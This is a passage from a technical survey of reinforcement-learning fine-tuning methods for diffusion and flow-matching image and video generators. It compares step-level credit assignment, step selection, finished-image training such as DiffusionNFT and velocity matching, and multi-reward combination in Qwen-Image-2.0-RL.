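Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*. It completes every state in five deterministic steps, however noisy the state is. They report that completions of one to three steps gave noisy rewards, although two, five and eight steps worked about equally well in their plotted comparison. All images in a group start from the same noise, so any difference between them comes from the random steps.

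DenseGRPO standardises gains separately at each step, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO standardises all the gains in a group together. Savani and colleagues found that gains and losses were largest in the early steps, which settle the composition, and shrank towards the end. Early steps therefore keep their greater weight in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. In DenseGRPO, a late step at which gains differ by 0.01 produces advantages as large as an early step at which they differ by 0.5, even if the late differences are only noise in the scorer. When Savani and colleagues tried standardising each step separately, training was slower but ended at a similar reward.

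Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needed one-third to one-half as many training iterations as Flow-GRPO to reach the same reward. Each iteration took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, so total training time fell by 20% to 40%. After training on PickScore, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for Flow-GRPO. Without classifier-free guidance, both methods scored 0.60.

A longer run used GenEval itself as the reward. After 400 GPU hours, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO had reached a score of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Since Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 in its original experiments, this result mainly shows that Stepwise-Flow-GRPO trains faster.

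### Credit for delayed effects

An early step may bring little immediate gain but make later improvements possible. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* introduces TurningPoint-GRPO (TP-GRPO), which gives extra credit or blame to steps that seem to affect later ones in this way. It calculates each step's gain as DenseGRPO does, then looks for turning points, where the score starts to move in the same direction as it does over the whole trajectory.

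Suppose the successive scores are 21.0, 20.8, 20.9 and 22.0. The trajectory gains 1.0 overall, but its first step loses 0.2. The second step gains 0.1, which reverses the trend and makes it a turning point. TP-GRPO gives this step a reward of 1.2, the whole rise from 20.8 to 22.0, instead of 0.1. A downward turning point can likewise receive a larger penalty. A separate rule allows the first step to qualify as a turning point.

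With the true V, this correction would be unnecessary, because V(x_(t-1)) already includes the step's expected later effects. The larger reward also reintroduces randomness from later steps. Because the choice of turning points depends on how the trajectory ended, the correction can bias the rewards. It may still help in practice, because a single deterministic completion can miss effects that V would include.

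In the rerun, TP-GRPO reached a PickScore of 24.73, compared with 24.02 for Flow-GRPO. Its text accuracy was also higher (97.2% against 95.8%), while DeQA was almost the same (3.96 against 3.97). The same tests included the branching part of TempFlow-GRPO, which reached a PickScore of 24.45. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, TempFlow-GRPO makes trajectories diverge at a chosen step and compares their final scores.

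It is unclear how much the turning points themselves contribute, because TP-GRPO also uses step rewards. Savani and colleagues tried a more general way of crediting delayed effects, giving each step a gradually shrinking share of all later gains, but it brought no significant improvement.

### Dividing up the final score

*CoCA* (Liao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the final reward among the denoising steps without scoring intermediate images. It measures the cosine similarity between each noisy image and the finished one, both in the compressed form the generator works with. Steps that increase this similarity more receive a larger share of the reward.

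If the similarity rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1 over three steps, the steps get shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A standardised final reward of 2 is split into rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, CoCA averages similarities over blocks of five steps to reduce fluctuations. As long as the similarity keeps rising, every step gets a reward with the same sign, so CoCA can't penalise a bad step in a good trajectory. Liao and colleagues say that the shares do not measure what caused the final score.

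CoCA changes the average policy gradient by giving some steps more influence than others. The CoCA paper argues that dividing up the reward leaves this average unchanged, because the shares add up to the original score. That is true if every step still receives the whole sum, but then the method changes nothing. CoCA leaves out the shares of earlier steps, which keeps the average the same only if those shares don't depend on what later steps do. They do depend on it, since each share is a fraction of the final score.

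That change can still speed up learning. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CoCA used scored images 25% to 100% more efficiently than DDPO, depending on the reward. With the LAION aesthetic reward, CoCA reached 7.58, DDPO reached 7.11, and splitting the reward equally between the steps reached 6.97. In a separate test, a fixed schedule that moderately favoured early steps helped a little, but a steeper one did worse.

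Liao and colleagues also tried scoring the clean image that the generator predicts at each step. This reached only 6.68, below ordinary DDPO, which is consistent with DenseGRPO's poor result for one-step completions. In the DenseGRPO paper, adapting CoCA to Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 23.31 to 23.63, a gain about a quarter as large as DenseGRPO's.

### Learning to judge noisy images

Another approach is to train a network to judge a noisy image directly. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to learn V itself. The original generator produces complete trajectories, and the network learns to predict the final reward from any state along the way by minimising the squared error. If three similar states lead to rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.5. The network can therefore approximate V without many completions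 from each state, provided it generalises well between states.

DPOK uses a similar network only as a baseline for the policy gradient. VARD instead uses the network's derivative to find how the image after a step should change to raise the predicted reward, and updates the generator's weights accordingly. This works even for a reward without a derivative, such as file size, because the learned network has one. A penalty on the distance from the original model's output at each step limits drift. The value network has to keep training because V changes with the generator.

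Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained with VARD on HPSv2 reached an average score of 0.3589 on four sets of new prompts. DRaFT-LV, which backpropagates directly through the scorer, reached 0.3536, and DDPO reached 0.2474. The DDPO figure comes from earlier work and is lower than the model's 0.2695 before fine-tuning, so it reflects a failed run, and DRaFT-LV is the fairer comparison. Dai and colleagues say VARD's main limitations are its dependence on the value network's accuracy and the extra memory needed to train that network alongside the generator.

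In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a preference model that can score noisy images. They start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reasoning that a network that can generate good images must also be able to recognise them. They remove its last three layers, add a small network that outputs a score, and train the resulting model on 1.4 million human comparisons. They add the same level of noise to both images in each comparison, and the model learns to predict which clean image people preferred.

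On the HPDv3 test set, the model agreed with people's choices in 74.0% of comparisons between clean images, 73.0% with noise at timestep 500 out of 1,000, and 65.1% at timestep 750. Its judgements are therefore least reliable for the earliest and noisiest denoising steps, which decide the composition.

The training method, Step-GRPO, draws six candidates for the next image from the same current image x_t, scores them and compares the scores. V(x_t) is the same for all six, so it cancels out. If the scores equalled V(x_(t-1)), the comparison would give the ideal step advantage, apart from scaling.

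With the same reward model, ordinary GRPO raised the HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 10.07, and Step-GRPO raised it to 10.28. Step-GRPO also learned about 3.5 times faster, measured in GPU hours. HPSv3 is not a very independent check, because it learned from largely the same human comparisons as the new reward model. Reward hacking is also a risk here, since a scorer for noisy videos accelerated reward hacking in the CoRe experiments.

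The same scorer can improve pictures without training the generator. Choosing the best of six candidates at every step raised the HPSv3 score from 8.95 to 9.49, but increased the time to generate an image from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds.

### Is a shared reward wrong or only noisy?

*DenseGRPO* describes the shared final reward as misleading. Savani and colleagues note that this reward also credits early mistakes that later steps correct. This happens in single trajectories, but the reward may still be right on average.

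Suppose that a step lowers the expected final score by 0.2, and that later steps add normally distributed random variation with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6. In about 37% of trajectories, the score still ends up higher than expected before the step, so a shared reward encourages the bad step. In the other 63%, it discourages the step. The average effect is −0.2, which equals the step's own contribution.

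If the shared reward were wrong on average, training would tend towards a worse model, and more images would not fix this. If the reward is only noisy, step rewards should mainly speed up training. Most of the evidence fits a noisy reward. Without a KL penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO also learned faster, and its final GenEval scores after PickScore training were equal or only slightly higher.

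DenseGRPO reaches a much higher PickScore, and Savani and colleagues also report higher final rewards in three of four settings. These results do not establish the first explanation, because noise can also keep a model's reward lower, particularly when training ends after a limited number of images. Clipping and standardisation complicate the comparison too, because with them neither kind of method follows the plain gradient exactly.

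A direct test would keep the generator's weights fixed, average the updates from both kinds of reward over very many images, and compare their directions. None of these experiments included this test. They show that a shared reward makes learning slower and sometimes unstable, but not that its updates are wrong on average.

Step rewards, however, can introduce errors that generating more images won't remove. The one-step completions in DenseGRPO and the predicted clean images in CoCA's tests both did worse than a shared final reward, probably because their scores were too inaccurate. A step reward helps only if it reduces noise by more than the error it adds.

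### Different rewards at different steps

When training uses several rewards, the denoising steps that matter for one may not matter for another. Huang and colleagues handled this by scheduling the weights of their prompt and identity rewards in advance. Newer methods calculate the weights from the images.

*Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two kinds of weight. The first depends on how much a step increases the similarity to the finished image, as in CoCA. The second kind is used to combine the advantages for different rewards, such as visual quality and agreement with the prompt, and is chosen to bring their total as close to zero as possible. If the two advantages are 1 and −1, equal weights give zero, and the image has no effect on training. If they are 1 and 0.4, all the weight goes to the 0.4. This is very cautious, so Li and colleagues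 add a term that favours larger totals. In their main formula, however, the mixture of rewards varies only between images, and only the overall strength changes from step to step.

*ReCAST* (2026) gives each reward its own set of weights over the steps, based on a "discriminability curve" for that reward. Earlier step-weighting methods used one curve for all rewards.

Even when each step gets a separate score for each reward, that score applies to the whole image. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) criticises step-based methods for overlooking the spatial structure of images. If a step improves a face but spoils a hand, a single score for that step covers both changes.

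## Choosing which steps to train, or training without the sampling path

Step rewards require extra image completions or an extra scoring network. Other methods keep the single score for the finished image and change which denoising steps are trained with it. A newer family of methods adds fresh noise to finished images and trains on those, much as ordinary diffusion training does, instead of using the sampler's steps.

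### B²-DiffuRL: last steps first, with branches

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 using B²-DiffuRL. The sampler took 20 steps per image. Training started with only the last 14 and gradually extended backwards to all 20. Hu and colleagues reason that once the late steps work well, the final score depends more on the early ones, so it becomes better evidence about them. This is true if training makes the late steps more consistent, not just better on average.

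The second part of the method is branching. The sampler runs once to the start of the training range, then finishes the image three times from there with different random draws. The three images share everything up to the branching point, so any difference between their scores comes from the steps after it.

Suppose images for a prompt have recently scored 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and three images from one branching point score 0.34, 0.31 and 0.27. Their standardised scores are 2, 0.5 and −1.5. B²-DiffuRL makes the last 14 steps of the best image more likely and those of the worst less likely. It does not train on the middle image or on the six steps that all three images share.

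Now suppose another branching point gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. All three are above the prompt's average, so there is no bad example, and the method keeps only the image furthest from the average, with a standardised score of 2.5. But the last 14 steps also get credit for the better state this branch started from. Subtracting the branch's own average of 0.333 would remove that credit. Step-GRPO makes this kind of comparison at every step.

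Hu and colleagues also counted how often a branch of three images contained both good and bad matches with the prompt. This happened in 66% of branches when branching began at the starting noise, 43% when it began with 14 steps left, 29% with ten and 8% with two. The early steps therefore have a large effect, but the second half of the trajectory can still determine whether an image matches the prompt well or badly.

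The main experiments used CLIP similarity between image and prompt as the reward. The table shows this similarity on new prompts, along with the inception score, a measure of diversity based on an image classifier.

| Prompts | CLIP, original | CLIP, DDPO | CLIP, B²-DiffuRL | Diversity, original | Diversity, DDPO | Diversity, B²-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals doing human activities | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 1.318 | 1.289 | 1.313 |
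| Coloured fruit and vegetables | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 1.413 | 1.332 | 1.358 |
| Two objects in a given position | 0.298 | 0.313 | 0.318 | 1.358 | 1.327 | 1.335 |

B²-DiffuRL matched the prompts better than DDPO in all three groups and lost less diversity. More than 80 people also compared sets of three images, one from each model, and most often chose B²-DiffuRL's as the best match for every kind of prompt.

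The sample pictures are more informative than the inception score, which depends mainly on which objects a classifier recognises. DDPO turned all the animal pictures into cartoons, while B²-DiffuRL kept the original model's styles. Images from one branch usually share a style, so style usually can't explain why one of them scores higher. This protection against style drift should weaken as training extends back to earlier denoising steps, because the images in a branch then have less in common.

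Training the late steps first beat DDPO on alignment even without branching, and adding branching improved alignment further. Branching was also what preserved diversity. Fifty rounds took about 36 hours, compared with 60 hours for DDPO, because each image needed updates for fewer steps.

B²-DiffuRL works with black-box rewards, but it needs a scorer that gives nearly identical images nearly identical scores. Hu and colleagues made 768 pairs of images that differed only in the last denoising step and looked the same. CLIP scores within a pair almost always agreed to within 0.01, but the reward from the DDPO experiments, which compares LLaVA's description of the image with the prompt, often differed by more. With such a scorer, branching late in denoising may train the generator on scoring noise.

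### Should training skip the early steps or the late ones?

*Do Less, Achieve More* introduces AdaScope, which trains only a middle section of the trajectory. At each step, AdaScope scores the clean image that the generator currently predicts. Training begins where the gains in CLIP agreement with the prompt stabilize and ends where the gains in reward stabilize. The reward must therefore give usable scores to these rough predictions, but those scores only determine which steps to train. The training signal is still the score of the finished image.

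In tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, AdaScope trained on average from step 5.3 to step 31.8. If the trajectories had 50 steps, as in the original DDPO experiments, it left out about five steps at the start and 18 at the end.

Adding AdaScope to DDPO cut the time to reach a PickScore of 22 from 13.2 hours to 5.4, and the time to reach a LAION aesthetic score of 7 from 12.3 hours to 5.2. Each batch took 42% less time, so the rest of the saving came from faster learning. Images were also more diverse at the same score. AdaScope shortened training for three other algorithms, including D3PO, but it lowered D3PO's ImageReward score from 0.89 to 0.76 when the model was trained for beauty.

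The paper argues that early steps are too chaotic and too far from the reward for useful training. Distance alone is not a good reason, since the plain policy gradient gives every step of a trajectory the same multiplier, which is therefore no noisier for the first step than for the last. Early steps may still be harder to train, because small changes to a very noisy image can lead to quite different pictures.

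The experiments don't settle this, because the main comparison removes early and late steps together. AdaScope also did better than several fixed ranges that started between steps 0 and 10 and ended between steps 30 and 40. That result supports adapting the range to the image, but it doesn't show that the early steps are useless, and most of the steps AdaScope leaves out are late ones.

In *Rhetorical Text-to-Image Generation via Two-layer Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce the weight of early steps without dropping them. They multiply the advantage by γ^t, where γ is below 1 and t is the number of steps left. With γ = 0.95 and their 50 steps, the last step would keep 95% of the advantage and the first only 8%. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to illustrate figures of speech such as "My bedroom is a pig sty" without drawing a pig. The model reached a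 higher reward than DDPO, but it also trained on prompts that added detail in stages, and no test isolated the discount. The result is therefore not evidence that early steps matter less.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, train every step but give each stage of denoising its own goal:

- **Early steps** earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
- **Middle steps** receive the final score. They also get a bonus for changing the predicted image when its match with the prompt improves, and a penalty for changing it when the match gets worse.
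- **Late steps** incur a penalty for moving away from the image that the original model would make.

With PickScore as the final reward, ordinary training took 10.4 hours to reach a score of 22.2. The middle-stage goal alone reduced this to 9.0 hours, and adding the early-stage goal reduced it to 6.8. Using all three goals took 6.6 hours. Early steps can contribute when they have a suitable goal. The two lead researchers also led the AdaScope study, so this work revises their own approach rather than testing it independently.

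Yan and colleagues also compared methods after training each to an aesthetic score of about 6. ImageReward was 1.00 for their method, 0.97 for B²-DiffuRL and 0.90 for DDPO. One measure of diversity was 0.653, 0.647 and 0.601, respectively. B²-DiffuRL was close behind their method on both measures, but not on the inception score.

Other evidence favours the early steps. In the Stepwise-Flow-GRPO experiments, gains and losses were largest at these steps, and in the CoCA experiments, a schedule that moderately favoured them helped a little. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL also emphasises these high-noise steps. They are also the most random steps in Flow-GRPO's sampler, which adds more fresh noise at higher noise levels.

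These findings conflict less than they seem to, because how much a step affects the picture is separate from how well a shared final score can train it. The branching counts show that early steps have a large effect. The experiments with step rewards and stage-specific goals show that training these steps helps when the signal suits them. AdaScope shows that training with the shared score can skip a few of them, at least on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

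The disagreement about late steps is harder to resolve. B²-DiffuRL trains the last steps first, while AdaScope drops roughly the last third of the trajectory. In the branching counts, the last six to eight of 20 steps still produced a mixture of good and bad matches in 16% to 28% of branches, so late steps can still affect the outcome. But the studies are hard to compare directly, because Hu and colleagues rewarded agreement with the prompt and used 20 large steps, whereas the AdaScope timings come from beauty and preference rewards and probably from smaller steps. Late training may also raise a preference score mainly by exaggerating details, as AdaScope's developers believe. A fair test would train the early, middle and late parts separately, with the same generator and reward.

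### DiffusionNFT: learning from finished images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid the question of which sampling steps to train. Their method keeps only the finished images and their scores. One round of training works like this:

1. The current sampling model makes a group of images for each prompt. Any sampler will do, including a fast deterministic one.
2. A scorer rates the images, and the program converts each score R into a weight r between 0 and 1.
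3. The program mixes each finished image with fresh noise ε at a random level, as in ordinary flow-matching training. The correct velocity is again v = ε − x0.
4. The network learns to predict velocities that lead towards well-scored images and away from badly scored ones.
5. The sampling model moves part of the way towards the newly trained one.

The weight in the second step is:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

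Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all the scores. If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and Z is 0.3, their weights are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

The loss compares two artificial predictions with the correct velocity. Writing v_θ for the prediction of the network in training and v_old for that of the sampling model:

loss = r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

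v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

The positive prediction v⁺ moves from the old prediction towards the new one, and v⁻ moves the same distance in the opposite direction. If an image has a high weight, the loss is low when v⁺ is close to the velocity that leads to it. If the weight is low, the loss is low when v⁻ is close to that velocity, so the new prediction must lie on the other side of the old one. (β is not the KL penalty's weight here. It controls the size of the change.)

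For a single noisy image, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

v_θ = v_old + ((2r − 1)/β) × (v − v_old)

With β = 1, the best of the four images moves the prediction all the way to its velocity, and the second-best moves it a third of the way. The third-best moves the prediction away by a third of the distance, and the worst moves it away by the full distance. A weight of 0.5 leaves the prediction unchanged. The factor 2r − 1 is the clipped advantage, so DiffusionNFT still compares images within a group, much as GRPO does.

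Zheng and colleagues' method differs from reward-weighted regression, whose weights can't be negative, mainly in pushing the model away from bad images. They report that training only on the positive part led to collapse.

The method accepts any numerical reward and doesn't need its derivative, but the scores must differ within a group. If they are all equal, every weight is 0.5 and the model learns nothing from that group, as in GRPO.

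### What happens to credit assignment

DiffusionNFT trains the network on finished images at every noise level, and the noise level determines what the network can learn. It assigns no advantage to sampled steps, so it doesn't have to choose which step in a trajectory should receive one.

Two images might have the same composition, but one has normal hands and a high score, while the other has malformed hands and a low score. After heavy noising, the two are almost indistinguishable, so their opposite weights nearly cancel and training does little to reinforce or discourage the composition. After light noising, the hands are still visible, and training can favour the normal ones.

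This separation only works on average. If a batch contains a well-composed picture with malformed hands but no good counterpart, training still pushes the generator away from the composition as well as the hands, because the score is one number for the whole image. Scorer errors, chance variation in small groups and the randomness of the noise added in training also remain. Reducing the effect of that noise takes little computation, because the program can noise the same image many times without generating or scoring another one.

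Methods like DiffusionNFT remove only the noise that the sampler's random draws add to training. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* compares their training target with Flow-GRPO's. When an image scores well, Flow-GRPO trains each step towards the next noisy image the sampler drew, which may lie in a different direction from the finished picture. DiffusionNFT and similar methods train towards the finished picture.

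### Speed and side effects

Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, raising its GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95, even with guidance. Across four tasks with a single reward each, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and reached better final scores.

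The rise from 0.24 overstates how much the model learned, because the same generator scores 0.63 with guidance before any reinforcement learning. Training therefore partly replaced what guidance already provides. This is still useful, because guidance normally requires running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without.

Faster training can also lead to reward hacking sooner. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, DiffusionNFT's ImageReward score fell to −0.81 after training on text rendering alone. DiffusionNFT reached a text accuracy of 0.93 and an ImageReward score of 0.97 in the velocity-matching paper's comparison, where the reward also included preference scores. The difference suggests that the choice of reward matters at least as much as the training rule.

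Zhu and colleagues attribute the risk to the moving reference model, which these methods use because the training images become increasingly unlike what a fixed reference would produce.

Their own method, Centered Reward Distillation, also trains on freshly noised images, but it gives the generator a definite target. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best generator p satisfies:

R(x0, c) = β·log(p(x0 | c)/p_ref(x0 | c)) + a constant for the prompt

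Nobody can compute the constant in practice, but it is the same for all images made for one prompt, so it cancels when training compares them. If two images have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 and β is 0.2, the logarithms should differ by 0.6/0.2 = 3. The ratio of the better image's probability to the other's should then be about 20 times what it was under the reference model. To estimate these probabilities, the method adds noise to each image and compares how accurately the two models predict the velocity. Once the logarithms differ by the target amount, the loss stops pushing them further apart, although updating the reference model can start the process again.

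This method also works without the reward's derivative, but the gaps between scores must be meaningful because each gap sets a target for how much the probabilities should change.

### Velocity matching

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* reduces several of these methods to one formula, called reward-based velocity matching (RVM):

loss = ½·[ r·‖v_θ − v‖² + b·‖v_θ − v_anchor‖² ]

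Here r is an image's reward weight, which can be negative. The first term moves the prediction towards the velocity of a good image and away from that of a bad one. The second term, with strength b, keeps the prediction close to an anchor, such as the original model's prediction.

DiffusionNFT is a special case of RVM in which the weight is 2r − 1 and the anchor is a moving average of the model. The weight and the anchor's strength always add up to β, so the loss has a minimum even for the worst image. RVM gives the same updates as RAM and AWM under other choices of weight and anchor.

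Without an anchor, the loss for a badly scored image has no minimum, because the prediction can always move further away. The RVM video experiments still worked without one. An anchor based on the original model with guidance improved agreement with the prompt (from 76.3 to 78.9 on the semantic part of VBench, a video benchmark) but slightly lowered the overall score, from 84.4 to 84.2.

The main test used the video generator Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters. VBench's dynamic degree measures how much the videos move.

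| Model | VBench overall | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 76.0 | 54.2 |
| Original, with guidance | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Flow-GRPO | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| DanceGRPO | 79.5 | 58.3 |
| RAM | 82.0 | 61.1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 83.0 | 63.9 |
| RVM | 84.1 | 75.0 |

Only RVM scored higher overall than the original model with guidance. The methods that train on finished videos did much better than the two that train on sampling steps, but RVM's lead over DiffusionNFT may come more from the reward than from the loss. On a second generator, SkyReels, the three methods that train on finished videos all used the same mixture of rewards. Their overall scores were nearly equal, at 86.6 for RAM, 86.3 for RVM and 86.2 for DiffusionNFT.

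The choice of reward had a much larger effect. When RVM trained on VideoAlign's scores alone, the dynamic degree fell from 54.2 to 2.8, meaning the videos had almost no motion. Replacing VideoAlign's visual-quality score with HPSv3 raised the overall score from 71.0 to 80.4, but the dynamic degree reached only 5.6. Adding a reward for measured motion brought it to 75.0.

RVM used about 525 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 6,171 for DanceGRPO. The DanceGRPO figure is extrapolated from timed parts of the process, and the two runs differed in length and batch size. At the same batch size, one round took 5.8 GPU hours with RVM, 13.5 with Flow-GRPO and 14.5 with DanceGRPO. RVM saved time through faster deterministic sampling without guidance and by training at fewer noise levels.

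For images, the paper compares versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained to render text. RVM reached a text accuracy of 0.95, against 0.92 for Flow-GRPO, and an ImageReward score of 1.34, against 0.95. However, RVM's reward also included PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP, while the Flow-GRPO figures appear to come from its original run, which trained on text accuracy alone. The gap in ImageReward is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two training rules.

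*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict the average velocity over a stretch of the path instead of the velocity at one point. These generators can make an image in very few steps.

### Wasserstein-tilted flow maps

The KL-penalised objective makes high-scoring images more common but does not alter any particular image. *Simulation-Free Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a transport cost, which measures how far training moves each image, so training changes each image a little to raise its reward.

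In a simplified version, the transport cost of moving an image from x to y is ‖y − x‖²/(2λ), so a larger λ penalises movement less. The best y maximises R(y) minus this cost, and for small λ it lies at about x + λ∇R(x), a short step in the direction that raises the reward fastest. A portrait with slightly dull lighting would become a similar portrait with better lighting, whereas training under a KL penalty would make the original portrait rarer. The actual method derives its cost from the motion of the original generator instead of using plain distance.

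The paper proves that this problem is equivalent to a deterministic control problem. The original generator moves each starting noise sample along a fixed path to one image. The controller adds a steering velocity along that path, and the best steering maximizes the final reward minus the transport cost. Because the process has no random sampling steps, credit for the reward does not have to be divided among them.

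Finding the steering normally requires running the whole path repeatedly. The method avoids this by starting from a flow map, a network that can jump directly from one point on the path to another. This makes training "simulation-free", but it requires a pretrained flow map rather than an ordinary diffusion model. The fine-tuned network is also a flow map, so it can generate images in a few steps without a separate training stage to speed it up.

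The paper demonstrates the method with HPSv2, which is differentiable. The method moves an image in the direction that raises its reward, which normally requires the reward's derivative, so it is probably less suited to black-box rewards such as an object count or a file size. Those might first need a learned, differentiable substitute, like the value network in VARD.

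## Combining several rewards in one large system: Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Most of the experiments above trained small open generators on one or two rewards. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used five rewards to fine-tune Qwen-Image-2.0, a flow-matching model that generates images from text and edits existing images. The team trained one copy for generation with three rewards and another for editing with two, then merged the copies into one model. All five rewards score only the finished image. Qwen-Image-2.0 already has a successor, Qwen Image 3.0, cited in *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

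### The five rewards

For generation, the most basic reward is alignment with the prompt. A vision-language model (VLM) checks the image in a fixed order of priority:

1. whether the right objects are present, in the right number
2. whether their colours, sizes, shapes and materials are right
3. whether they are in the right positions
4. whether actions and poses are right

An image that fails a check at the top of the list gets a low score whatever its other qualities. If the prompt asks for three yellow kites above a red tent, an image with only two kites scores low even if every colour and position is correct. In a plain sum of the four checks, the correct colours and positions could make up for the missing kite. But if every image in a group lacks a kite, the cap makes all the scores low and close together, which gives GRPO little training signal.

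The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting, texture and overall artistic quality. The portrait reward, used for pictures of people, checks for wrong finger counts, distorted features and unnatural proportions, and also scores facial attractiveness. Researchers had criticised earlier preference models for unintentionally favouring attractive faces. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL rewards attractiveness deliberately, so the trained model may well make people better-looking than the prompt requires.

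For editing, the instruction-following reward takes the original image, the instruction and the edited image. The VLM splits the instruction into core and secondary requirements, then checks whether the edited image meets them and is coherent.

The other editing reward compares face embeddings. Xu and colleagues added it because they found that a VLM-based consistency score did not reliably detect small changes to a face. This finding fits the suspicion of Huang and colleagues that vision-language models overlook small differences in texture and colour. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the same project, lists a visual-consistency reward meant to keep the unedited parts of an image unchanged, but no separate face scorer.

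### Absolute ratings or choices between pairs

Except for the face scorer, all the reward models are fine-tuned Qwen vision-language models that reason in writing before they give a score from 1 to 5. The reward is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

R(x0, c) = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose the reward model gives one image probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another image 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the rewards are the average scores weighted by probability, 4.2 and 3.8, so GRPO can still use the difference between the images.

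The reward models learned from absolute ratings, in which a person scores one image at a time. Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on choices between two images, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and fine-tuned the generator with each type in turn. They report that absolute ratings led to better textures and fewer defects. Their explanation is that a rating records how good an image is, while a choice records only which of two is better.

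The evidence is a visual comparison of images for three prompts, and the report gives no accuracy figures for the two scorers and no user study. The annotators' instructions also differed. Those who rated single images judged quality and realism, while those who compared pairs had to consider the match with the prompt first, then distortions, then texture and beauty. Xu and colleagues argue that good generators rarely fail on the first two criteria, so texture and beauty decided most choices. Even so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rating format.

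Their explanation also applies only partly to GRPO, because GRPO uses just the relative gaps between scores in a group, and a Bradley-Terry scorer provides those too. Absolute ratings are more clearly useful for choosing training prompts, where the size of the gaps matters.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

To combine the rewards, Xu and colleagues standardise each one within the group of images for a prompt, then take a weighted sum:

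A_i = Σ w_k × (R_k,i − mean of R_k in the group) / (standard deviation of R_k in the group)

The sum runs over the rewards k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. Suppose four edits of the same photograph each have an instruction score from 1 to 5 and a face similarity of at most 1, and both rewards have weight 0.5.

| Edit | Instruction score | Face similarity | Advantage if the raw scores are added first | Advantage if each score is standardised first |
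|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.09 | −0.04 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.70 | −0.57 | −0.09 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.60 | −1.34 | −0.86 |

Edit A follows the instruction best but has the least similar face. Adding the raw scores gives edit A the highest advantage, because instruction scores vary by 2 points in this group and face similarities by only 0.3. The generator would learn to follow instructions even when that means losing the person's identity. When each reward is standardised separately, edit A's strength and weakness cancel out, and edit B, which does well on both, gets by far the highest advantage.

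Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced the method for language models in *GDPO*. They point out that adding rewards before standardising them loses information even when the scales are equal. Suppose that one of two answers fails two yes-or-no checks. GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other answer passes one check or both. Standardising each check separately makes the advantages twice as large when the other answer passes both. In their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming, this led to better results than ordinary GRPO.

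When each reward is standardised separately, the "illusory advantage" can arise in any of them. If the four faces were almost equally similar to the original, their tiny differences would have as much influence as the differences in the table.

Weights may not determine which rewards a model prioritizes either. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, a model may concentrate on the easy one even if it has the lower weight. They got better results by counting the easy reward only once the hard one passed a threshold. The cap in Qwen's alignment score works on a similar principle, but only within that score.

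Xu and colleagues also vary the reward weights by type of prompt to keep the generator from converging on one dominant style. The portrait reward counts more for portrait prompts, and the alignment reward counts more for prompts that ask for lettering.

### Training choices and the failures behind them

The sampler takes 40 deterministic steps to make each training image. When Xu and colleagues trained at all 40 noise levels, reward hacking began and the images deteriorated within a few iterations. They then trained at only some of the levels, mostly high-noise ones, which determine the picture's layout and content. They consider these levels harder to exploit.

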